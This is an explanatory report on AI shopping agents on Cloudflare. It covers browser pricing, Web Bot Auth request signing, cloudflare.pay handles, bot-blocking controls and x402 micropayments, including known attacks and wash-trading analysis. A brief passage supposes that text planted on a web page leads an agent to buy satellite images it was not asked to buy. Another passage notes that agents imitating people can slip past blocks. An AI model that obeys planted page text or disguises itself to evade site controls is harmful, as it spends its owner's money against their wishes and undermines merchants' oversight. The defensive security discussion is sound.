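Kitesurf on Browser Run was still free in November, within per-account limits, and Cloudflare has not announced a price for use after the beta. Under the current rates in Cloudflare's *Pricing*, customers on the paid plan get ten browser hours a month and pay $0.09 for each additional hour. Those who control a browser directly also pay $2.00 for each simultaneous browser above ten.

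Neither charge depends on memory or processor time, although Cloudflare's documentation describes them as what drives a customer's bill. Nugraha points out that a slower browser would cost more under these rates. At the benchmark's speeds, a million screenshots take 319 hours in Kitesurf and 177 in Chromium. After the ten included hours, Kitesurf would cost about $27.80 and Chromium about $15.02, so Kitesurf would be more expensive, though only by $12.78.

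For now, the savings go to Cloudflare, which can run more browsers on the same machines. It may pass the savings on through lower prices or higher limits. Customers who run their own copy benefit more directly, because they pay for the processor time it uses.

#### Independent tests

There seems to be no independent comparison of Kitesurf with Chromium yet. Copes tried Kitesurf on his own homepage and got a screenshot in 2.6 seconds through Cloudflare's public test site, and in 1.9 seconds when he controlled the browser from a script. The fonts, images and two-column layout came out correctly, but Kitesurf ignored his request for a sharper image. These were single runs on a simple page, so they show that the browser works but are weak evidence of its speed. A seller or buyer can learn more by opening the shop on the test site and trying the exact task.

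### Other browsers for agents

eesel AI compared ten alternatives in August and recommends trying Browser Run's Chromium first, since the switch takes a couple of minutes. Competing services also run browsers in the cloud, and some go further than Cloudflare in displaying complicated pages. Kernel, for example, has offered a preview of browsers with graphics processors and reports that they reach 60 frames a second, six times the rate of its regular ones. That could help an agent use a furniture shop's 3D room planner, which Kitesurf can't display at all.

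Agentic browsers are a different kind of product, which Palo Alto Networks' *What Are Agentic Browsers?* defines as browsers that carry out tasks with the user's own identity and access and remember context between sessions. Such a browser may already be logged in to a shop that has the owner's address and card on file, so it can complete an order more easily, but it also gives a manipulated agent far more to misuse. An agent that compares lamps in a fresh Kitesurf session has no logins to abuse, so an owner could use Kitesurf to compare products and open the logged-in browser only for the shop they have chosen.

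## How a merchant checks an agent and decides whether to serve it

When an agent's browser opens a shop's page, the shop receives a request from a computer in a data centre. The request usually has a User-Agent line naming the software, but any program can copy another program's line. The network address is harder to fake, but many companies rent computers from the same cloud providers, so the address often identifies only the provider. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature that the shop can check to recognise an agent's operator from one visit to the next. The shop learns much less about who is paying and whether they wanted the purchase.

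*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of the method. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google. The document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A working group there has adopted the draft and intends to make it a standard. It dates from 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. Details change between versions, and some bots still send one of the signature lines in an older format. Sites may choose whether to accept that format.

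### How an agent signs a request

Suppose a company with the domain agents.example.org runs an agent that wants rainfall records from data.example.com.

1. The company creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on its own domain, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory.
3. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few facts, including the seller's domain and an expiry time.
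4. The software adds the signature to the request, along with the address where the seller can find the public key.
5. The seller's software fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature.

The request looks roughly like this, with the long strings shortened:

```
GET /rainfall/2025 HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example.com
Signature-Agent: buyer="https://agents.example.org"
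Signature-Input: buyer=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="buyer");
    created=1796126400; expires=1796126700;
    keyid="k7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: buyer=:Zm9v...:
```

The first two lines are the same page request a browser would send. The Signature-Agent line gives the domain that publishes the key. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, and "@authority" stands for the seller's domain. The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, mean that the signature dates from noon UTC on 1 December 2026 and expires five minutes later. The keyid is a fingerprint of the public key, which helps the seller pick the right key if the file lists several. The last line is the signature.

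### What the seller checks

The seller's software accepts the signature only if it passes these checks:

- It matches the public key and the signed parts of the request.
- It has not expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
- It covers the seller's own domain. A signature made for another shop fails here.
- The key comes from the address in the Signature-Agent line.

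A shop could easily get the last check wrong by looking up keys only by fingerprint. For example, a fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example and send a properly signed request, so that the shop stores the key. The fraudster could then sign a second request with the same key but give the address of a well-known agent company. The shop would find the stored key, accept the signature and credit the request to that company. The company couldn't detect or stop this, because the shop never contacts its site. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the address it came from.

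Sometimes the seller can't complete the check, for instance because the operator's site is down. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as "unverified" rather than as having an invalid signature, and judging it by the seller's other bot-detection methods. They add that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a bot, a person or someone trying to hide.

A shop can run these checks itself or leave them to a service that receives its traffic first, as Cloudflare does for its customers. Few small shops will want to write this software, so most will probably use a service.

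### What can go wrong with a valid signature

The signature in the example covers the shop's domain but not the page. Until the signature expires, anyone who gets hold of the request can reuse the signature to request any other page on data.example.com. Agents can prevent this by also signing the page's path and the type of request, which the draft recommends but doesn't require.

Orders need more protection, because their details are often in the body of a request, which the signature normally doesn't cover. Someone could change a quantity from 1 to 100 without invalidating the signature. HTTPS encryption makes that hard for an outsider, but not for a compromised service that handles the request along the way. An agent can make such changes detectable by also signing a digest, a short value computed from the body. The draft makes this optional because most bots only fetch pages, but a shop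 that accepts signed orders should require it.

A shop can also require a one-time number in each signature and reject any number it has seen before. To do this reliably, it must check and record the number in one uninterrupted step, for the same reason that a wallet must reserve money before it approves a payment.

If a private key leaks, the operator can remove the public key from its file, but it can't notify every shop that has stored a copy. In the draft's example, shops may keep a copy for a day, so a thief could keep signing requests as the agent for up to a day after the operator noticed the leak.

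### What a cloudflare.pay name adds

In the September draft, a site identifies an agent by the address that publishes its keys, such as agents.example.org. That address is already readable, and the operator can replace the keys without changing it. Papper presents the cloudflare.pay handle as a readable name for a "not-very-readable keypair", but it adds little readability for an owner who has a domain. The handle is more useful to someone without a domain, and it would connect the agent to a Cloudflare account and eventually to a wallet.

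The two systems could work together. Since research.example.cloudflare.pay is a web address, Cloudflare could publish the agent's public key there, and sellers could check it in the usual way. Cloudflare hasn't said it will. Publishing the key there would make Cloudflare responsible for the link between name and key, because whoever controls an address decides which keys appear there.

A separate handle for each account could also help sellers tell apart customers who use the same platform, provided the platform passed it on. The draft expects the company that provides a bot to sign the bot's requests. If a chatbot company signs for all its users' shopping agents, a seller sees one address for perhaps millions of people.

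Lee and Becker are experimenting with a different remedy for what they call transitive trust. A site owner, they note, may trust Stripe without trusting everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a weekend project. Under their proposal, a request that passes through other companies' systems carries a line such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`, so the site can see which operator it came from. The site still can't identify the individual customer, and it can rely on the line only if it trusts the companies in between.

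Meunier and Major also give privacy advice that fits poorly with a permanent name. They recommend keys that represent a role or company, because sites could use a key tied to one person to track that person. They also recommend avoiding long-lived key identifiers where possible. A company's purchasing agent can follow this advice and still have a handle, but for a freelancer with one Cloudflare account, the handle would amount to a lasting personal identifier.

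### Four questions about a customer

Suppose a company that sells satellite images receives a signed $900 order from an agent calling itself purchasing.example.cloudflare.pay. The seller might want to know four things:

| Question | What could answer it | What the August launch provided |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender hold the key? | A valid Web Bot Auth signature | Nothing new, since Web Bot Auth already existed |
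| Which account is behind the agent? | A handle linked to the agent's key | A reserved name, but no link to a key yet |
| Who is the legal person? | A checked company registration or identity document | Nothing |
| Did that person authorise this purchase? | A confirmation or signed order from the owner | Nothing; the planned spending limits would show only general permission |

On launch day, cloudflare.pay did not help merchants answer any of the four questions. If Cloudflare links handles to keys, merchants will be able to answer the one about the account. That would be useful, but narrower than the aim Prince described, which was to let businesses know who sent an agent.

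The seller can't identify the person or company behind the account from the handle, because the account holder chose the name without having to prove any right to it. Cloudflare may have a paying customer's billing details, but it hasn't offered to share them with sellers. If the order turned out to be fraudulent, the seller would have to ask Cloudflare, perhaps with a court order, who owns the account.

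Authorisation is even harder to check. Meunier and Major explicitly leave it out of their protocol, along with delegation, which means passing authority from one party to another. In one of their examples, Alice's agent opens a page through a remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone what Alice wanted.

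A payment from a Virtual Wallet would add some evidence that someone had given the agent money and that the order was within the limits. But it wouldn't show that the owner wanted that purchase. The owner may have given the agent $900 for weather data, and text planted on a web page may have led it to buy satellite images instead. Visa's protocol for shopping agents, which builds on Web Bot Auth, is meant to provide more evidence of what the owner wanted.

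Many sellers don't need all four answers. A seller paid three cents in advance for an API call needs almost none of them, and a seller offering a free trial mainly needs to recognise the account. A seller needs to know who the legal person is if it extends credit or if a licence limits who may use the images. Authorisation matters most when the buyer can dispute the charge. Payment in advance would reduce the risk on the $900 order, but the owner might still say the agent had no permission and ask for a refund.

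### Cloudflare's controls for search, agent and training bots

A shop on Cloudflare's network can also set rules for whole classes of bots, and those rules may allow or block an agent before anyone checks its signature. Since July 2026, site owners on every plan, including the free one, have had separate controls for Search, Agent and Training bots. For Search and Agent, they can allow these bots, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages where Cloudflare detects ads.

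The Agent control matters most to a shop that wants sales from agents. It covers both agents that operate a browser and chatbots that fetch a page to answer someone's question. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, each block applies to the Verified bots in a class and to some unverified ones, so a shop that blocks agents will also turn away those that identify themselves.

"Verified" is Cloudflare's label for bots whose operators have shown that they represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. A valid signature alone doesn't earn it. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare used to allow Verified bots by default, but now they can enter only if the site's owner allows their class. Cloudflare still blocks non-verified bots by default, they add. This seems to apply only to sites that use its bot-blocking tools, such as Bot Fight Mode, because other sites have no such rule to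 enforce. On sites that do, Cloudflare may still block an agent whose developer signs every request but has not gone through verification.

These rules can penalise honest agents. If a shop blocks all agents, it can easily stop one that declares itself, while one that imitates a person may get in and buy. Lee and Becker answer that a dishonest operator could lose its trusted status on all the sites behind Cloudflare's network. That threat is serious for a large company with a reputation to protect, but weaker for a small operator, since Web Bot Auth does not prevent an agent from dropping one address and starting again under another.

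The basic controls also can't separate reading from buying. Cloudflare has a class called Transact for bots that check out on a person's behalf, but the controls available to everyone cover only the other three classes. A shop that wants agents to compare its products but a person to place the order needs its own rule for the checkout pages.

The Training control affects search too, because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler both to index pages and to collect training data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that a site that chooses Block now shuts out all three crawlers, and so loses any listing in those companies' search results that depends on crawling. That would usually be a costly mistake for a shop. The milder Disallow option, which Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced on 15 September, lets those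 crawlers in for search and asks the companies not to train on the pages. It also blocks crawlers used only for training, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The shop has to trust the three search companies to respect the request, and Microsoft doesn't plan to support it until early 2027.

Some shops may prefer to allow training. Lee's *Say it once* gives the example of a furniture shop that wants chatbots trained on information about its products, so that they might suggest one when someone asks for a sofa for a small flat.

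### The defaults for new sites

Cloudflare announced one set of defaults in July and a different one in August, and this has caused confusion. Both concern new domains:

| Class | Plan of 1 July | Revised plan of 21 August |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent | Blocked on pages with ads | Allowed, but not stated for sites that earn money from ads |
| Training | Blocked on pages with ads | Allowed, or Disallow if the owner says the site earns money from ads |

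The July plan was due to start on 15 September, and PYMNTS reported that the blocking had begun. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's post, in which Cloudflare promises new customers outside publishing that it won't add blocks on their behalf. For sites that depend on ads, the only change Lee mentions is to Training.

Lee's post is the better guide because it comes from Cloudflare and is more recent than the July plan, so a new shop without ads probably starts with agents allowed. Cloudflare added to the confusion because its documentation still showed the July wording when Rijo checked it in late September. An owner can check whether agents are allowed under "Configure AI bot policies" in the site's security settings, which is worth doing before looking for other reasons that agents don't visit.

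New customers also get Bot Preference Sync, which copies these choices into the site's robots.txt file. Lee says this matters because some crawler operators use a mismatch between the file and the actual blocks as an excuse to ignore the owner's wishes. The tool works only with whole classes, so a shop that blocks agents in general but has a deal with one agent company would have to turn the sync off and edit the file by hand.

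### Agents that identify themselves and agents that don't

Once a shop allows agents in general, it still has to decide how to treat each visitor, a decision that Papper leaves to businesses. These are reasonable choices in four common cases:

| Visitor | What the shop can do |
|---|---|
| An agent that declares itself | Serve it, keep a record of its behaviour, and perhaps offer it better terms |
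| An undeclared agent that behaves like a person | Serve it like anyone else, and ask for more proof only where the shop takes a risk |
| An undeclared agent working at machine scale | Limit, charge or block it, or ask it to sign its requests |
| An agent that claims a free trial or discount | Require a name for the offer, and otherwise sell at the normal price |

When an agent declares who it is, the shop can keep records and count requests under that name. But a limit on requests per name can be unfair to a popular service. If one operator's address sends 6,000 requests in an hour, the cause could be one faulty agent or 600 customers who each opened ten pages. The shop should look at what the requests are for before cutting the operator off. It also has to build its own record of each agent's behavior, because Web Bot Auth provides no way for sites to share their opinions of an agent.

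Papper compares Cloudflare's approach to undeclared agents with the treatment of people who use a VPN, a service that hides a visitor's network address behind a shared one. He writes that unidentified visitors aren't inherently untrustworthy but "need to prove themselves more". One way sites can ask for this proof, he says, is Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs.

The comparison works only up to a point, because a person on a VPN can pass a test designed to detect bots, while an honest agent should fail it. The agent could prove itself in other ways, by signing its requests, paying in advance or asking its owner to take over, but Papper doesn't explain which of these a site should accept. Until sites offer such alternatives, "prove themselves more" may mean that the agent has to get a person to help, which is the problem Cloudflare set out to solve.

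Neither Papper nor Lee and Becker describe cloudflare.pay as automatically slowing agents that don't declare themselves. A site can still set its own limits or use tools that block bots.

A merchant is often better off leaving alone an undeclared agent that behaves like a person. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 visitors are such agents, and the shop gives everyone a test that drives away 3% of people. The shop loses about 28 of its 950 human visitors to stop 50 agents, some of which came to buy. The same test might make sense on a sign-up page that offers free credit, where each false customer costs money.

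The shop has a stronger reason to act when an agent downloads all 20,000 product pages every hour, because this costs the shop money whether or not the agent's owner buys anything. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, the shop can respond with a 403 error and a request for a signature. An honest operator can then send a signed request. Refusing to sign doesn't prove that an operator is malicious, but the shop has no obligation to serve its agent for free.

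Some people have good reasons to stay unidentified. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may not work for anyone except users who can accept being identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They suggest private rate limiting as one possible answer, which in principle would let a site limit how much each visitor does without learning who the visitor is.

### One person, 50 agents and a free trial

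A free trial is where an account name would help a seller most. Suppose a mapping service gives each new customer a week of access worth $20, and one person sends 50 agents to sign up. If the service treats every agent as a new customer, it gives away:

50 agents × $20 = $1,000

The loss depends on how the service counts customers:

| The service gives one trial to each... | Trials this person can get | Value given away |
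|---|---|---|
| Agent | 50 | $1,000 |
| Web Bot Auth address | Up to 50 | Up to $1,000 |
| Handle, if the person has one Cloudflare account | 1 | $20 |
| Handle, if the person has five Cloudflare accounts | 5 | $100 |

Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because the person can publish keys at 50 different addresses. If all 50 agents instead use a commercial platform that signs for everyone, the service sees a single address. It might then allow only one trial for the whole platform and turn away thousands of honest customers.

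With handles, the service would count agent1.example.cloudflare.pay and agent50.example.cloudflare.pay as one customer and give that customer one trial. An agent that showed no handle could still buy access at the normal price. This won't work until sellers can check that an agent belongs to a handle.

Even then, someone who opened 50 Cloudflare accounts could claim the full $1,000. Handles would probably stop casual abuse, such as a developer whose agents each happen to ask for a trial. Someone who sets out to cheat would have to open more accounts, but each might take less than $20 worth of effort.

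Limiting each handle to one trial can also be unfair to legitimate customers. A web agency might run agents for 50 unrelated clients from one Cloudflare account. Each client could be a real prospect for the mapping service, but only the first would get a trial. The service could make exceptions on request, but someone would have to review those requests.

A seller whose product costs only a few cents to try could charge for test calls instead of offering a free trial. If each of the 50 agents made ten test calls at three cents each, the seller would earn $15 instead of giving away $1,000, and it wouldn't need to know whether the agents belonged to one person or 50. It would lose any customers whose agents had no way to pay.

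## How an agent pays for a single web request

A seller that charges for test calls instead of offering a free trial has to collect a few cents from a program it has never dealt with. The x402 protocol builds this payment into the web request. An agent requests a resource, receives a price, signs a payment and sends the request again. The method suits cheap data and API calls, but few of the sellers researchers can identify have earned more than small sums from it.

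### How an unused status code became a payment protocol

Every reply from a web server carries a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402, Payment Required, has existed since the 1990s, but VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026) notes that the standard reserved it for future use and that browsers and servers never did anything sensible with it. On 6 May 2025, Coinbase released x402, a protocol that uses the code. Erik Reppel, Nemil Dalal and Dan Kim wrote it, according to API Evangelist, a site that follows API standards.

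Cloudflare joined in September 2025. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, by Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, reported that sites on the company's network were already sending bots more than a billion 402 replies a day. Bots often ignored them, partly because there was no standard way for a program to read the price or find out where to pay.

Coinbase has since handed x402 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The x402 Foundation began work there on 14 July 2026 with about forty member organisations. The x402 code is open, so a seller can accept x402 payments without Cloudflare or Coinbase. In practice, most payments pass through a few companies that run facilitators, which are services that check payments and submit them to the blockchain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security study, found in May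 that three facilitators handled most of the volume.

### One payment, message by message

Suppose an agent wants a year of rainfall records that data.example.com sells for $0.01 through Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway. The gateway answers on the seller's behalf, Coinbase acts as facilitator, and the payment takes place in USDC on the Base network. Following the description by VAR/LOG/CZ, the purchase goes like this:

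1. The agent requests the records in the ordinary way.
2. The gateway replies with status 402 and puts the price and terms in a header (a line that accompanies a web message) called PAYMENT-REQUIRED.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment authorization. The agent repeats its request with the authorization in a header called PAYMENT-SIGNATURE.
4. The gateway verifies the authorization and passes the request to the seller's server.
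5. The server returns the records to the gateway.
6. The gateway has the facilitator settle the payment, which means moving the USDC on the blockchain, and the agent receives the records.

The price arrives in an encoded form. Decoded, and with the long strings shortened, it looks roughly like this in version 2 of the protocol, the current one:

```
{
  "x402Version": 2,
  "error": "PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header is required",
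  "resource": { "url": "https://data.example.com/rainfall/2025" },
  "accepts": [{
    "scheme": "exact",
    "network": "eip155:8453",
    "amount": "10000",
    "asset": "0x8335...",
    "payTo": "0x51c7...",
    "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
  }]
}
```

The *x402 Specification v2* defines this message. Each entry under "accepts" describes one way to pay, and the agent picks one, though here there is only one entry. The scheme "exact" means a fixed price, and "eip155:8453" is the identifier for Base. USDC divides each dollar into a million units, so an amount of 10,000 is one cent. "Asset" identifies the USDC token, and "payTo" is the address of the seller's wallet.

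The agent's reply contains a signature and the six facts that it covers, which the payments company PayAI lists in its documentation:

```
"authorization": {
  "from": "0x857b...",
  "to": "0x51c7...",
  "value": "10000",
  "validAfter": "1796126400",
  "validBefore": "1796126460",
  "nonce": "0xf374..."
}
```

The agent authorizes a transfer of one cent from its wallet to the seller's within 60 seconds. The authorization includes a nonce, a random number that identifies it. After the payment goes through, the USDC software on Base rejects any attempt to reuse the nonce.

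After settlement, the agent also gets a receipt in a header called PAYMENT-RESPONSE. According to Fireblocks, which runs its own facilitator, the receipt contains the transaction's identifier, the network and the payer. The agent's owner can use the identifier to find the transfer on the public blockchain.

The gateway also sends the seller's server a signed token with each paid request, and Cloudflare strongly recommends that the server check it before releasing any records. Otherwise, someone who found the server's direct address could bypass the gateway and download the records for free.

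### Who holds the money at each moment

The cent goes from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. The facilitator only submits the transfer, and neither it nor Cloudflare holds the money at any point.

| Stage | Where the cent is | If the exchange stops here |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has received the price | Buyer's wallet | Nobody has lost anything |
| The agent has sent its authorization | Buyer's wallet | The money can still move until the authorization expires |
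| The server has prepared the records | Buyer's wallet | The seller has done the work without being paid |
| The facilitator has settled the payment | Seller's wallet | The buyer has paid but has no records |
| The agent has the records | Seller's wallet | The purchase is complete |

Circle, which issues USDC, is responsible throughout for the dollars that back the tokens. The seller can spend the USDC or exchange it for ordinary money in a bank account.

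The order of the steps determines who bears the risk if the server fails. Some x402 sellers take payment before they deliver, as in the flow documented by Polygon, a rival blockchain network, where the facilitator settles the payment before the server sends the resource. If the server then crashes, the buyer has paid for nothing. In Cloudflare's flow, the server prepares the records before any money moves. A failure at that stage therefore costs the buyer nothing, as long as the gateway doesn't settle the payment when the server returns an error.

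### Paying without delivery and paying twice

The buyer is most at risk just after settlement. If the connection drops then, the agent has paid a cent and received nothing. If its software treats this as an ordinary network fault and starts again, it gets a new price, signs a new authorization with a new nonce and pays a second cent. The old nonce can't prevent this, because it only stops the same authorization from going through twice.

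The agent's software can avoid a second charge by looking up the old nonce on the blockchain before it signs anything new:

- If the nonce has been used, the payment went through. The agent should ask for the records again with proof of that payment.
- If the nonce is unused and the 60 seconds have passed, the authorization has expired and can never go through. The agent can safely sign a new one.

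The proof helps only if the seller keeps a record of paid requests and will answer the same one again. An agent that retries without checking could keep paying until it reaches its spending limit.

Sellers can lose money too. Verifying an authorization doesn't reserve the funds, so a buyer's wallet may be empty by the time the facilitator tries to settle. The gateway can then withhold the records, but the seller has already used computing time on them. The loss is tiny for a rainfall file, but when an AI model works for several minutes on an answer, the computing could cost more than the seller earns on many ordinary sales.

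Researchers have shown that attackers can exploit these weaknesses in practice. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes five cheap attacks that either get service without payment or make a buyer pay for nothing. The researchers tested the attacks experimentally and proposed fixes. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* lists five properties that a correct x402 system must have, including that each authorization works only once and that a payment stays tied to the purchase it was made for.

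The second property takes extra work because the six signed facts don't identify the resource. The blockchain shows that one wallet paid another a cent, but not that the cent was for rainfall records. The seller's software has to connect the payment to the request. A seller who writes that software from scratch can easily get this wrong, which is a reason to use a well-tested gateway.

IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft for a competing payment method, requires sellers to reject a payment offer that has expired or already been used. It also lets a seller verify a payment and then refuse access for another reason, such as a rule against certain customers. An agent therefore needs to handle a refusal after a valid payment without paying again.

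A buyer can't ask a bank to reverse an x402 payment. Cloudflare lists "zero chargebacks" among the advantages of stablecoins, and it is an advantage for sellers who charge one cent per call. But the gateway allows prices of up to $100 per request, and a buyer who pays that much and receives an empty file can get a refund only if the seller chooses to give one.

### What it costs to pay one cent

The usual argument for stablecoins is that card fees make tiny payments impossible. stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments* gives Stripe's standard American price as 2.9% plus $0.30. On a one-cent API call that comes to:

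$0.01 × 2.9% + $0.30 = $0.30029

The seller would pay 30 cents to collect one.

A transfer on Base also has a fee, called gas, which pays the network to process it. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base and estimated their total gas at about $355,583. That is an average of $0.0026, or about a quarter of a cent. The fee doesn't depend on the amount, so the two methods compare like this:

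| Price | Card fee | Card fee as share of price | Average gas as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.30 | 3,003% | 26% |
| $0.10 | $0.30 | 303% | 2.6% |
| $1 | $0.33 | 33% | 0.26% |
| $10 | $0.59 | 5.9% | 0.026% |
| $100 | $3.20 | 3.2% | 0.0026% |

Stablecoins cost the least at every price here, but the gas fee on a one-cent payment is not negligible. The gateway's minimum price is $0.001, which is less than half the average gas fee. Sellers don't notice because facilitators currently pay the gas. If facilitators pass the cost on, sellers will lose money on the cheapest calls unless gas gets cheaper.

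The table leaves out service fees. A facilitator that charged a tenth of a cent per payment would raise the cost of paying for a one-cent call from 26% to 36% of the call's price. In October, VAR/LOG/CZ found no published fee for Cloudflare's gateway. Buyers and sellers may also pay to convert between dollars in a bank and USDC.

Combining many small purchases into one payment can make a card cheaper. Suppose a crawler reads 10,000 pages in a day at one cent each. A single card payment of $100 costs $3.20, while 10,000 separate transfers on Base cost about $26 in gas, roughly eight times as much. But somebody has to count the purchases and trust the crawler's operator to pay at the end of the day, so this works only for customers with an account. x402 is most useful when an agent buys once or twice from a seller it may never visit again.

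Allen and colleagues proposed adding combined billing to x402 itself. In their "deferred" scheme, the agent signs a promise to pay, the seller delivers immediately, and payment follows later in one sum, by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The delay would also leave time to settle disputes. The seller has to know who made the promise, so the proposal relies on the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth.

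### From charging crawlers to charging any program

Cloudflare first tried to use the 402 code in a system called pay per crawl, before its work on x402. *Introducing pay per crawl*, published on 1 July 2025, describes how the system let website owners charge AI companies' crawlers. An owner set one price for the whole site and chose whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it.

A crawler could request a page and get the price in the 402 reply. It could also state a maximum price in its first request, and if the page's price was lower, it paid only that lower price. Cloudflare recorded a charge only when the page was delivered.

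Publishers and crawler operators both needed a Cloudflare account with payment details, and crawlers had to sign their requests. Cloudflare acted as merchant of record, the company that officially makes the sale and handles the money. It added up the purchases, charged the crawler's operator and passed the earnings on to publishers. An operator with no billing arrangement couldn't pay, so for its crawler "charge" had the same effect as "block", except that the reply included a price.

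The Monetization Gateway, whose waitlist opened exactly a year later, removes the need for an account with the seller:

| | Pay per crawl | Monetization Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner can charge for | Web pages | Web pages, datasets, APIs and MCP tools |
| Who can pay | Crawlers registered with Cloudflare | Programs that can pay over x402, subject to the beta's restrictions |
| Price | One price for the whole site | Separate prices for different requests |
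| How the seller gets the money | Cloudflare collects it and passes it on | It goes directly to the seller's wallet |

Sellers set prices by writing rules. Cloudflare gave several examples of what it had in mind in July:

- One cent for every request to a premium part of an API.
- Up to $2 for generating an image, depending on the computing power used.
- A tenth of a cent per upload plus one cent per megabyte, so a 25-megabyte file would cost $0.251.
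- $0.99 for each customer support problem that the service resolves, and nothing if it fails.

Cloudflare also planned a rule for APIs that already have subscribers. If a program sent a request without a valid key, the gateway would replace the usual "401 Unauthorized" reply with a 402 and a price. An agent without a subscription could then pay for a single call, while existing customers would notice no change.

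In the version VAR/LOG/CZ describes, a rule can depend on things such as the visitor's country, software or cookies. The seller can charge everyone, or charge only verified bots so that people can keep reading for free. In the second case, an unverified bot may also get the page for free, unless the seller blocks it another way.

A price can be fixed or variable. With a variable price, the agent authorizes a maximum, and the seller's server reports afterwards how much the agent used. The agent usually can't check that report. If it authorizes $2 for an image that should cost 20 cents, a faulty server or dishonest seller could claim the whole $2. The maximum is therefore the figure to compare with the agent's budget.

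Variable prices were rare on x402 before the gateway. Ling and colleagues found in June that only 259 of about 25,000 advertised resources offered them, and that 185 of those belonged to one address that had never received a payment.

### The closed beta

The gateway's closed beta has been open to American buyers and sellers since 30 September 2026. VAR/LOG/CZ reports that sellers also need a Cloudflare account more than 60 days old, a payment card on file and a domain that has run through Cloudflare's network for at least 30 days.

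The early sellers mostly offer things that a program would buy one request at a time. They include Cloudflare's own AI Gateway; Ceramic.ai, which charges a fixed price to search an index of more than 40 billion web pages; and Stocktwits, which sells data on what investors are saying about particular shares.

The most informative case is API2PDF, which converts web pages and documents to PDF files. It used to require registration and, after the first month, a card. According to Cloudflare, more than half of potential customers dropped out because of this, though some may have left because they no longer needed PDFs. The service now responds to a request without an API key by quoting a price, which varies with use. Cloudflare does not report how many agents have paid since, but dropping the registration requirement could make a real difference to this kind of seller.

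The gateway is a poor fit for most news sites and blogs. An AI company can download an article once and use it in thousands of answers, so a charge for one request captures little of its value. Cloudflare directs these publishers to another programme, Pay Per Use. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) says this programme pays publishers for the uses that AI companies report. Publishers therefore depend on honest reporting, whereas the gateway can count requests itself.

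By 22 November, Cloudflare had published nothing on payments since its beta announcement, so the gateway was probably still in closed beta in early December. Cloudflare plans a wide release by early 2027. Sellers outside the United States can't use the gateway yet, but they can accept x402 payments through other software.

### How much real business x402 carries

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026, according to Ishtiaque's *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million, with other networks included. The largest category was payments to run AI models, followed by data and search.

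FintecDaily reports that 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, most often between one and ten cents. The average was about 30 cents because a minority of larger payments made up most of the money. Even if every payment in the 87% had been for ten cents, they would have totaled only about $14 million of the $50 million.

PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) treats agents' growing purchases as a sign of a practical market. The total number of payments is weak evidence for that, because anyone can send money back and forth between their own wallets. Facilitators pay the gas, so doing this costs the sender almost nothing.

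Ling and colleagues tried to measure how much of the traffic was of this kind. They examined the payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all. For each one, they traced where the payer's money had come from and where the seller sent it next. If one wallet had funded hundreds of payers and then received the money back from the seller, the payments were probably not sales to independent customers.

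| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any known group | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, one wallet sent 337 others $40 or $50 each. Those 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned more than 98% of the money to the original wallet.

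Some payments in the internal group could reflect real purchases, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. The unattributed payments may not all be genuine either. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from that group to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. Real, independent business on Base was therefore somewhere between that figure and $20.3 million over nine months. Blockchain data can't narrow this range much, because some genuine sellers aren't in the catalogue.

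The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base directed payments to only 811 different recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, just over half still returned a price.

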